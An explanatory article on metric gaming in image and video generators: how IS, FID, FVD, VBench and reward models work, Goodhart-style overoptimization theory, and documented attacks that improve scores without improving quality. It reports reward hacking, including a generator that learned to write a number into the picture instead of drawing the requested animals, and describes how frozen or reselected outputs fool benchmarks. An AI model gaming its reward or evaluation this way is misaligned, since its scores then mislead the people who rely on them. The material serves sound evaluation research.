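# Metric gaming in image and video generation: when benchmark scores rise and human preference does not

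## What the automatic scores measure and how a generator is optimised for them

Image and video generators are neural networks that turn a text prompt into a picture or a short clip. Developers compare them mostly with proxy metrics, automatic scores that stand in for human judgement of quality, because asking people is slow and expensive. LaVie, a text-to-video model, scored higher than three other models on two measures of how steady a clip stays from frame to frame, yet about half of the clips it made for prompts about moving subjects barely moved. In *VBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) wrote that the two results were probably connected, because a nearly static scene can score high on consistency.

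Adding motion can also lower a video's subject consistency score. *Frozen by the Mean* (2026) describes a method for restoring motion to generated video. On two models, Wan2.1-1.3B and LTX, more clips moved but the subject consistency score fell. These two measures don't show whether viewers prefer the videos with more motion.

### Inception Score, FID and FVD

The Inception Score comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), a paper on generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of that period. An evaluator runs each generated image x through Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The output is a list of probabilities, p(y|x), one for each category y. Averaging those lists over all the images gives p(y), the overall mix of categories. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*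 (2019) gives the formula as

IS = exp( average over images of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is large when the classifier is confident about each single image and the images together cover many categories. If every image gets the same probabilities, each divergence is zero and the score is 1. If the classifier is certain every time and the images spread evenly over all the categories, the score is 1,000. Hence the range in *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023), from 1 to the number of classes. No real image enters the calculation, and variety within a category makes no difference to it: a generator that produced one convincing picture per category, over and over, would earn the maximum.

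The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, brings in real images. Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The evaluator passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception and records, for each image, the activity of a hidden layer, which is a long list of numbers known as features. A network in this role is a feature extractor. The evaluator then treats each set of features as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and summarises it by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ. With 1 for real and 2 for generated, the distance, as Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, write it, is

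|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

and lower is better. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows when the typical generated image has different features from the typical real one. The second term compares the covariances, that is, how much each feature varies across the set and which features vary together (Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix). With a single feature it shrinks to (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6. The distance is then 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the 0.16 is the price of producing too narrow a range of pictures. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero even if they differ in every other respect, and Unterthiner and colleagues concede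 that a Gaussian seldom describes the underlying data accurately.

"Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video" introduced the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which keeps the formula of the Fréchet Inception Distance but replaces the Inception feature extractor with I3D. I3D is a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips, so it has to respond to the order of events as well as the appearance of each frame. The paper tested this choice on real videos with two kinds of damage: spatial damage to single frames (black rectangles, blur, random noise) and temporal damage (swapped frames, or several videos interleaved or spliced together). Every extractor tested detected the damage to some degree, but Inception applied frame by frame was generally worse at detecting temporal damage.

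FID and FVD can only measure differences that the extractor's features capture. A network trained to name objects mostly keeps information about objects and may discard the rest, so the distance can change without any visible change in the output, and visible faults can have no effect on it. The distance also depends on sample size. Unterthiner and colleagues drew two separate sets from the same collection of real videos and still found a distance above zero, because small samples give noisy estimates of μ and Σ. An FVD computed on more videos can be lower even if the generator hasn't improved, so fair comparisons need equal sample sizes.

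### VBench

*Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), a survey, calls these older metrics too limited for judging a video overall and identifies VBench as a likely standard. In VBench, Huang and colleagues split "quality" into 16 sub-scores, each with its own set of around 100 prompts. The Quality score combines the seven that measure how the video looks and moves, and the Semantic score combines the nine that measure whether it matches the prompt.

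Subject consistency shows how the steadiness measures work. The evaluator extracts features from every frame with DINO, an image network sensitive to changes in an object's identity. It then compares each frame after the first with the first frame and with the one just before it, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way. The score is the average over frames and clips. A clip that repeats one frame throughout therefore scores exactly 100%.

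The table lists all seven Quality sub-scores and their shares of the final VBench Total. It also shows how a clip of identical frames would score, derived from the supplement to *VBench*.

| Quality sub-score | Method | Share of Total | Clip of identical frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Similarity of DINO features between frames | 12.3% | 100% |
| Background consistency | The same, with features from CLIP, a network that matches images to text | 12.3% | 100% |
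| Temporal flickering | Average pixel difference between neighbouring frames, on static scenes only | 12.3% | 100% |
| Motion smoothness | Remove every second frame, rebuild it by interpolation, measure the error | 12.3% | At or near the ceiling |
| Dynamic degree | Share of clips that contain clear motion | 6.2% | 0% |
| Aesthetic quality | LAION aesthetic predictor, frame by frame | 12.3% | Unchanged |
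| Imaging quality | MUSIQ, a predictor of blur, noise and over-exposure | 12.3% | Unchanged |

Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because some models produced static videos even for prompts that described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures. The evaluator uses a network named RAFT to estimate how far each part of the picture shifts between frames, averages the largest 5% of those shifts so that small moving objects count, and classifies the clip as moving or still. A clip that just clears the threshold therefore counts as much as one with far more movement.

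For the Semantic score, the object detector GRiT checks object class, multiple objects, colour and spatial relationship. Separate networks recognise human actions and scenes. The remaining sub-scores (appearance style, temporal style and overall consistency) compare video features with text features.

Combining the 16 takes three steps. According to AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, a guide to one implementation, the evaluator first rescales each raw value to (raw − min)/(max − min), with a fixed minimum and maximum for each sub-score. The next step is to average within each group. *T2V-Turbo* (2024), which presents a video model trained on reward feedback, lists the weights: 1 for everything except dynamic degree, which gets 0.5. Last comes the Total, in which Quality counts four times as much as Semantic:

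Total = (4 × Quality + Semantic) / 5

With these weights, a model could in theory raise its Quality score by generating still clips, because the half-weight on motion is too small to offset the gains in steadiness. The figures that Huang and colleagues published for LaVie give a Quality score of 78.8. If every LaVie clip froze on a single frame that looked as good as before, the four steadiness measures would rise to their maximums and add 4.6 points, the loss of all motion would subtract 3.8, and Quality would be 79.5. VideoCrafter, which shows the most motion of the four models, would gain more, rising from 74.9 to 77.2. A frozen model would also do worse on sub-scores such as human action, and a fall of about three points in Semantic would cancel LaVie's gain in the Total.

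Other designers have tried to fix this problem within the consistency score. *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for video models meant for robotics, calls near-static video a "shortcut" and penalises it. If a clip's measured motion falls below a threshold, the benchmark multiplies its subject consistency score by the ratio of that motion to the threshold, so a clip with a quarter of the required motion keeps a quarter of its score.

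The Quality score may also miss malformed objects. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DisCa*, compared ways of speeding up HunyuanVideo, a large video model. One ten-step method produced visibly malformed objects, and their own variant at the same speed did not. Quality rose only from 80.6 for the first method to 81.3 for theirs, while Semantic rose from 60.9 to 68.2. They concluded that Quality, despite its large weight in the Total, barely responds to faults that would ruin a video in practical use, and they used Semantic as their main measure. Their general claim calls for a little caution, because the visual evidence is a handful of clips and Semantic is also the score on which their method gains most.

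Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged in *VBench-2.0* that many aspects of the original benchmark were approaching saturation, meaning that good models all score near a metric's ceiling and it no longer separates them. The new benchmark has 18 sub-scores under five headings: human fidelity, controllability, creativity, physics and commonsense. Language models do much of the scoring. For a complicated plot, one model describes the video in words and a second decides whether the description fits the prompt. For a simpler change, a model that takes video as input answers several overlapping questions, such as whether a river starts out blue, whether it ends up brown, and whether its colour changes at all. Specialist detectors cover the rest, including three networks that detect deformed hands, faces and bodies. All of these scores are still proxy metrics, because they depend on a judge model's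 assessment.

### Human preference and the models that predict it

Human preference is usually measured by showing raters two outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which raters choose its output. Huang and colleagues used this method to check VBench, counting a tie as half a win. For each prompt, they sampled five videos from each of four models and compared all six pairs of models, which gave 30 comparisons. They told raters to judge one aspect at a time and ignore everything else. This is a sensible way to test a sub-score, but it does not measure overall preference, because a rater asked only about consistency can correctly choose a frozen video.

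Public voting sites pool a much larger number of choices. Visitors see outputs from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, a system first devised for chess. Under the usual scale, a model rated D points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their matchups. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%. The ratings depend on which prompts visitors enter and who votes.

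Human votes are too slow to guide training directly, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer. The standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Elo formula on a different scale. The network gives each output a single number r, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the human choice in each pair more probable, by minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser). The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, and a reward of, say, 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison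 with other scores.

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2023, are widely used reward models for still images. Each is a pretrained network that relates images to text, trained further on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. The video counterpart is VideoAlign, described in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues prepared 16,000 prompts, generated 108,000 videos with 12 models, and hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The annotators also gave each video a mark from 1 to 5. At every dataset size, reward models trained on the pairwise comparisons predicted human choices more accurately than those trained on the marks. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason is that a rater can often see a difference between two videos that deserve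 the same mark.

They also found that a network trained with the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which has no place for ties, often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators had called equal. They switched to a version that allows ties, set so that two videos with identical rewards tie two times in three. In the common design, which reads all the scores off the end of the combined video and prompt, they found that the same video could receive a different visual-quality score when the prompt changed. Reading visual and motion quality before the prompt removed this dependence. The common design could have rewarded a generator in training for the wording of a prompt.

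### How a score becomes a target

The most direct route is to train on the score. Liu and colleagues state the usual aim as raising the average reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from the original generator:

maximise: average reward − β × KL( new generator ‖ original generator )

The smaller β is, the further the new generator can move from the old one to raise the score. Policy-gradient methods pursue this aim by trial and error. The trainer generates outputs, scores them, and adjusts the generator to make the high scorers more likely. This works with any score, including a yes-or-no count such as dynamic degree. If the scorer is a neural network, the trainer can instead pass gradients through it, calculating how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score and using the result to adjust the generator's weights. This needs fewer trials, and it optimises the generator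 directly for whatever the scorer responds to, sensible or not. Liu and colleagues also used gentler methods. They trained directly on preferred and rejected pairs, trained with extra weight on high-reward examples, and used the reward to steer a video during generation, without retraining.

Selection can have a similar effect without training. In best-of-n selection, the developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If 5% of a model's clips are frozen and the score always ranks frozen clips first, the clip chosen from 20 samples will be frozen 64% of the time.

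Developers also use benchmark scores as a convenient way to select among models. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, and each can run with different settings, such as how many steps it takes or how strongly it follows the prompt. The search can be large; the study that introduced FVD trained and compared 3,000 models. Picking the top scorer from so many favours real quality, but also quirks of the metric and luck in which samples were drawn, and the score alone is not enough to tell these apart.

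In prompt rewriting, a language model expands a short prompt into a detailed description before passing it to the generator. Users may well get better videos this way, but if a developer rewrites the prompts for only one model in a comparison, part of the difference in score is due to the rewriting. Finally, developers choose which benchmarks, sub-scores, rival models and runs to publish. A developer who measures ten things and reports only the best three improves the reported results without necessarily improving the model.

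In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong for generators, because scores and human judgement sometimes rise together even when a generator is trained to raise the score. But a correlation between the two that was measured before anyone optimised for the score may not survive the optimisation.

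Metric gaming, then, is raising a score in ways that do not improve the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Most of the routes above need no bad faith. Gradient updates can raise a score this way without anyone planning it, and a researcher who picks the highest-scoring checkpoint usually believes it is the best. If LaVie led on consistency because its clips hardly moved, that was metric gaming too, though nothing suggests that its makers were trying to cheat.

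## Theory: why optimising an imperfect measure can stop improving quality

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and only some can make quality fall. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, according to what breaks the relationship between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The regressional effect comes from noise. Every score reflects both quality and error, so a developer who keeps the image with the highest score tends to keep one that the scorer overrates. This happens with any inexact measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. Choosing images by score still improves quality, but by less than the scores indicate.

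In the extremal effect, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where score and quality are no longer related as they were before. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run training an image generator on the reward model HPSv2, in which the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severely over-saturated colours. Sometimes the score is too simple, so it fits ordinary outputs but fails on unusual ones. In other cases, the relationship between score and quality itself changes at the extreme. VBench's subject consistency score is plausibly an example of this. Among clips that move, a higher score can mean that fewer objects change shape, but a score near 100% mostly means that nothing moves.

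The causal effect appears when a developer increases something that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Images optimised for PickScore or HPSv2 often contain too much detail, according to *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), and a higher reward does not necessarily make them better. This is possibly because stronger generators made pictures that were both better and more detailed, so the reward model learned to give detailed images higher scores. Adding detail would then raise the score without improving the image. In the simplest version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, only the score changes. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an example in which the task was to draw a given number of animals and a network that takes in both images and text scored the results. The generator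 learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals.

The adversarial effect requires a second party with goals of its own. In model comparisons, that party would usually be a developer who knows how a benchmark calculates its score. If a high VBench Total brings customers, a developer could submit a version of the model that produces videos with less motion to score higher, and the Total would become a worse guide to quality because people rely on it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The animal-counting generator is not an example of this effect, because training only reinforced pictures that happened to score well.

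### Choosing the best of 100

To calculate the regressional effect, suppose that score = quality + error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean score.

If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The winning score is then 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 on average. Quality accounts for half of the variance and therefore half of the gain, or 1.77. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the variance is 5 and the average winning score rises to 5.61, but the part due to quality falls to a fifth of that, or 1.12.

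More samples are a poor substitute for a better scorer. Picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 images with the noisier score gives an average quality of about 1.72, while picking from only 100 with the more accurate score gives 1.77. Comparisons of score gains, however, depend on the units. If the developer divided each score by its own standard deviation, both scorers would show the same gain of 2.51 with 100 images, which would hide the difference in quality.

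Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both averages at zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional effect as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. A developer who knows how noisy the scorer is can shrink the reported gain to a realistic one. This does not recover the lost quality, because the images stay in the same order, so the same one is selected.

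### How quality can rise and then fall

In this model, expected quality is a fixed share of the score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, however large the error. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that something other than independent normal noise had to be involved. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change in the region that optimisation reaches.

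Rare, very large errors can change this result. Suppose a fault makes the scorer whose error has a standard deviation of 1 add the same very large bonus to one image in a thousand, regardless of quality. The table shows the average quality of the winning image.

| Images generated | Ordinary error only | With the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

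With 10 images, the fault rarely occurs. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one image gets the bonus, and an image that wins this way is usually close to average in quality. In a much larger pool, the winner's quality would partly recover, because many images would get the bonus and the better ones would tend to win.

When a score's error is heavy-tailed, selecting the top scorers from a larger pool can stop improving quality, because a larger pool keeps turning up larger errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. They assumed that error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly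 stricter sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to that of unselected outputs. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, their average quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality's, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

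However, error that is independent of quality cannot make selection worse than choosing at random. For any given amount of error, a better output is more likely to clear the threshold than a worse one, so the selected outputs are on average at least as good as the unselected ones. The same argument applies to best-of-n selection. If people on average prefer a random output to the top scorer, the error must depend on quality in some way. Some researchers reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases like this, where optimising the proxy lowers quality. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, adopts a definition in which a generator that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the generator it started from.

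Such a loss can occur when the generator drifts outside the reward model's training data. Suppose colour intensity c varies from −1 to 1 in the training images, with 0 as the original generator's usual level, and people's average rating is c − c²/4. Within this range the simple rule "score = c" is wrong by at most 0.25, so a reward model could learn it and still predict votes well. A generator trained on that score will keep raising c. People's ratings rise until c reaches 2, then fall, returning to the starting level when c is 4. When c is 6, the score is still rising, but the rating is −3. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general mechanism, in which a part of the relationship too small to notice in the observed range becomes important outside it.

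A reward can also be insensitive to a fault from the start. *ReDiF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make image generators faster. Its reward comes from pretrained feature extractors and, like FID, barely responds to changes that their features miss. When training continued past its planned length, the images developed structured artefacts that the reward did not penalise.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

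To measure how far optimisation has gone, researchers often use the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original:

KL = average, over the new generator's outputs, of log( new probability / original probability )

The KL divergence between the new generator and the old one is zero if nothing has changed. It is about 3 if the new generator makes its typical outputs 20 times more probable than before. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

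The calculation is harder for diffusion models, which build an image or video from noise in many small steps. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the KL between the finished images has no closed formula, and uses the sum of the KLs at each step as an upper bound. For a video generator, *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) computes the stepwise version as a weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' predictions. This sum can overstate how much the finished clips have changed.

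Developers penalise KL divergence from the original generator during training because a reward model should be most reliable near that generator. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original generator has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. Retraining it so that one output in 200 scores above 1,000 raises the average score by at least about 5 points, for a KL of only 0.07. If instead one output in 200,000 scores above a million, the gain is at least as large and the KL is 0.00014. Almost every output stays the same, so average quality hardly changes, but the average score can be raised without limit.

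Real reward models may not behave this way. Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high reward, but producing the best text they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality, which their reassuring theorems require them to be. A score with a fixed maximum, like most VBench sub-scores, prevents unlimited gains from rare outputs but not the kind of drift in the colour example.

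### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. They tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in quality followed two curves:

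best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. Both curves peak where their slope is zero:

- For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. The peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at twice that distance.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β × e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

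A small change in β can greatly change how many samples best-of-n needs to reach its peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples. Halving β moves the peak to a KL of 16, which takes about 24 million. A developer who selects with a robust reward model may therefore never reach the peak. Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL, since its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

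"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links α to the regressional effect and β mostly to the extremal one. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the paper interprets as greater robustness. The best-of-n curve, whose form was chosen using data with up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite. In the experiments, a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early and did not improve the quality available at a given KL, though the paper cautions that this could depend on the training settings.

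Later work supports the general picture for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. It halved the error of a quadratic fit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model the gain cannot exceed

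σ × √( 2 × min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The KL part closely matches the best-of-100 example: it allows a gain of at most 2.69, and a perfect scorer would achieve 2.51. Once KL exceeds the logarithm of the data, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model in place of people, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log M). In one typical case this explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion only doubles it.

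### Evidence from image generators

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) partly tested this on images in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They generated 16, 64 and 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and kept the one that each scorer rated highest. The images chosen by BLIP-2, a general image-and-text network, got worse as the pool grew. The other scorers generally did better, though some of their choices also looked less realistic in larger pools. On prompts that specified a number of objects, BLIP-2 scored only 0.57 for telling good matches from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance, while PickScore scored 0.73. This fits the idea that image quality peaks sooner when the scorer is less accurate. But the evidence on pool size consists of example images at only three sizes, which is too little to test the shape of a curve.

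The value of a KL penalty for images was also unsettled in 2024. *PRDP* (2024) compared its own method, which has a KL penalty, with one that has none, training both on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt. The method without the penalty came to generate similar images for every prompt, while PRDP preserved the match to the prompt. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not fully explain the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, wrote that both KL penalties and early stopping still lacked statistical evidence.

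Researchers can therefore use theory to show that a score and quality can diverge, and what shapes the divergence can take, but not to predict where it begins for a particular metric and generator. The point where quality peaks depends on α and β, which researchers can only estimate by measuring quality as optimisation proceeds. Both values also change with the reward model's size and training data. To find out whether HPSv2 stops being useful at step 100 or step 1,000, a developer has to ask people to rate outputs from several points in the run.

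## Tests that change a score while quality stays the same

Researchers can attack a metric to test how closely it follows quality. They hold the quality of a set of outputs fixed, or deliberately ruin it, and measure how much the score changes.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

In *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018), Shane Barratt and Rishi Sharma raised the Inception Score by directly adjusting the pixels of images. The resulting images looked like noise but scored about 900 out of a possible 1,000. Real photographs score far lower. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232 for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The Inception classifier can be confident about a pattern that no person would recognise, so Barratt and Sharma only had to find such patterns for enough categories.

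FID compares generated images with real ones, but this does not prevent the attack. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set from ImageNet. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs.

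The small samples explain part of that gap. 512 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features well, so even real photographs end up far from the reference, whereas Chen fitted the noise directly to the reference statistics. But the weakness remains with larger samples. In another test, Chen made a set of features that fell into two clusters but had the same mean and covariance as the features of real images. With 2,000 samples, this set had an FID of 24.5, and a second set of real features had 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

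The Fréchet distance can be zero even when real and generated images have different distributions. Suppose the values of one feature among real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while half the generated images have a value of −1 and the other half have a value of 1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the Fréchet distance is zero, although no generated image has a value near 0, the most common value among real images.

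### Reselecting images to lower FID

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID substantially by choosing which of a generator's images to score. They generated more images than they needed and kept a subset in which the classifier's top ImageNet categories occurred about as often as they did among real images. The chosen images looked no better.

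The attack works because Inception's features are closely tied to its category decisions. Inception has no category for a human face, so it labels a portrait by whatever else is in the picture, such as a bow tie or a seat belt. A set of portraits with a realistic share of bow ties can therefore get a lower FID even if the faces are no better.

In a more general version of the attack, the researchers gave each image a weight and used an optimiser to find the weights that minimised FID. A metric's perceptual null space is the set of changes to a group of outputs that alter the score without changing how good the outputs look. An improved score is weaker evidence of better quality when this space is larger.

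### Flicker at equal frame quality

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, suspected that FVD depends mostly on how each frame looks and only weakly on how one frame follows another. To test this, they took real clips from six datasets and made two damaged copies of each. In one copy, every frame had the same distortion, so the picture was poor but steady. In the other, each frame had a new distortion of the same strength, so the picture was equally poor and also flickered.

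The test used two distortions, motion blur and an elastic warp that stretches parts of the picture, and averaged the results over five strengths. FID on the individual frames differed by at most 1.1% between the two copies, which confirmed that frame quality was about equal. A larger change in FVD therefore had to come from the flicker.

The table compares the standard FVD, which uses I3D features, with the same distance computed on VideoMAE-v2 features. VideoMAE-v2 was trained mainly to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled videos. The variant in the table was then trained further on Something-Something-v2, a set of clips of people handling everyday objects, in which different actions often look alike in a single frame.

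| Distortion and dataset | Change in FID from flicker | Change in FVD (I3D) | Change in FVD (VideoMAE-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, FaceForensics (talking faces) | −1.1% | +3.6% | +258.7% |
| Motion blur, Sky Time-lapse | +0.3% | +35.7% | +473.0% |
| Elastic warp, FaceForensics | −0.2% | +51.3% | +488.1% |
| Elastic warp, Sky Time-lapse | +0.3% | +123.5% | +641.4% |

The standard FVD rises with flicker, and it rises a good deal with the elastic warp. The blur result on FaceForensics is the weakest of the twelve that Ge and colleagues obtained. The figures don't include a measurement of how much worse people find the flickering copies, so there is no correct percentage to compare them with. The clearest sign of trouble is that FVD ranked two sets of videos in the wrong order. A steadily warped set scored 317.10, while a set with slightly milder warping and severe flicker scored 310.52,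 which is lower and therefore better. Ge and colleagues wrote that most people would find the steady set closer to the originals, which is their own judgement rather than the result of a vote.

The percentages also depend on how strong the distortion is. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) rebuilt the test on UCF-101, a dataset of human actions. Flicker raised the standard FVD by 41% with the mildest blur but by only 7% with the harshest, because the harshest blur had already made the distance so large. A small percentage can therefore mean either that I3D's features respond weakly to flicker or that heavy blur accounts for most of the distance.

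To separate these explanations, Lee and Kim split the distance into parts. The Fréchet distance between two bell-curve clouds of features equals the average squared distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other by the cheapest route. Each direction in feature space accounts for a share of that travel, and over a full set of perpendicular directions the shares add up to the whole distance. Lee and Kim found the ten directions along which steady blur moved the features most, and the ten along which added flicker moved them most. They then measured how much of the distance between the real clips and the flickering ones lay along each group. (The groups overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.)

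With I3D, 66% lay along the blur directions and 27% along the flicker directions, compared with 18% and 61% with VideoMAE-v2. The difference between the two networks on the single strongest flicker direction persisted at every strength of blur. This supports the claim of Ge and colleagues better than the percentages do.

The same tendency appeared, less strongly, with a real generator. Lee and Kim produced 2,048 clips with ModelScope, a text-to-video model. With I3D, the blur directions accounted for about twice as much of the distance between these clips and real ones as the flicker directions did. With VideoMAE-v2, the two shares were equal.

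### Frozen clips with a better FVD

Ge and colleagues also adapted the reselection attack to video. Reselection on its own would leave room for doubt, because a video generator's clips vary in quality and an optimiser might simply find the ones with better motion. So they removed all motion first:

1. Generate 16,384 clips with one model, eight times as many as the final score requires.
2. Replace each clip with its first frame, repeated 16 times.
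3. Give each frozen clip an adjustable number w and let it count in proportion to e^w when calculating the mean and covariance. Adjust all the numbers by gradient descent, for 300 steps, to minimise the FVD.
4. Draw 2,048 clips with probabilities proportional to e^w and calculate their ordinary FVD.

The results for DIGAN, a video generator from 2022, on Sky Time-lapse were:

| Features | Moving clips | Frozen clips | Frozen and reselected |
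|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (standard FVD) | 157.13 | 230.64 | 115.55 |
| VideoMAE-v2, as above | 174.79 | 408.17 | 362.84 |

Freezing the clips raised the standard FVD by 47%. Reselection then halved it, so the frozen clips scored better than the same model's moving clips. With VideoMAE-v2, freezing more than doubled the distance, and reselection recovered only 11%.

This was the most extreme of ten combinations of model and dataset. On the same dataset, reselected frozen clips from TATS, another video generator, scored almost as well as its moving clips (126.32 against 125.62). In the other eight combinations, the reselected frozen clips still scored clearly worse than the moving ones. With StyleGAN-V on FaceForensics, for example, the frozen clips scored 242.04 and the moving clips 56.22. The comparison also favours the frozen clips, because only they were reselected. When Ge and colleagues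 reselected DIGAN's moving clips too, the FVD of those clips fell to 54.39, so a developer who could choose clips freely would still do better with motion.

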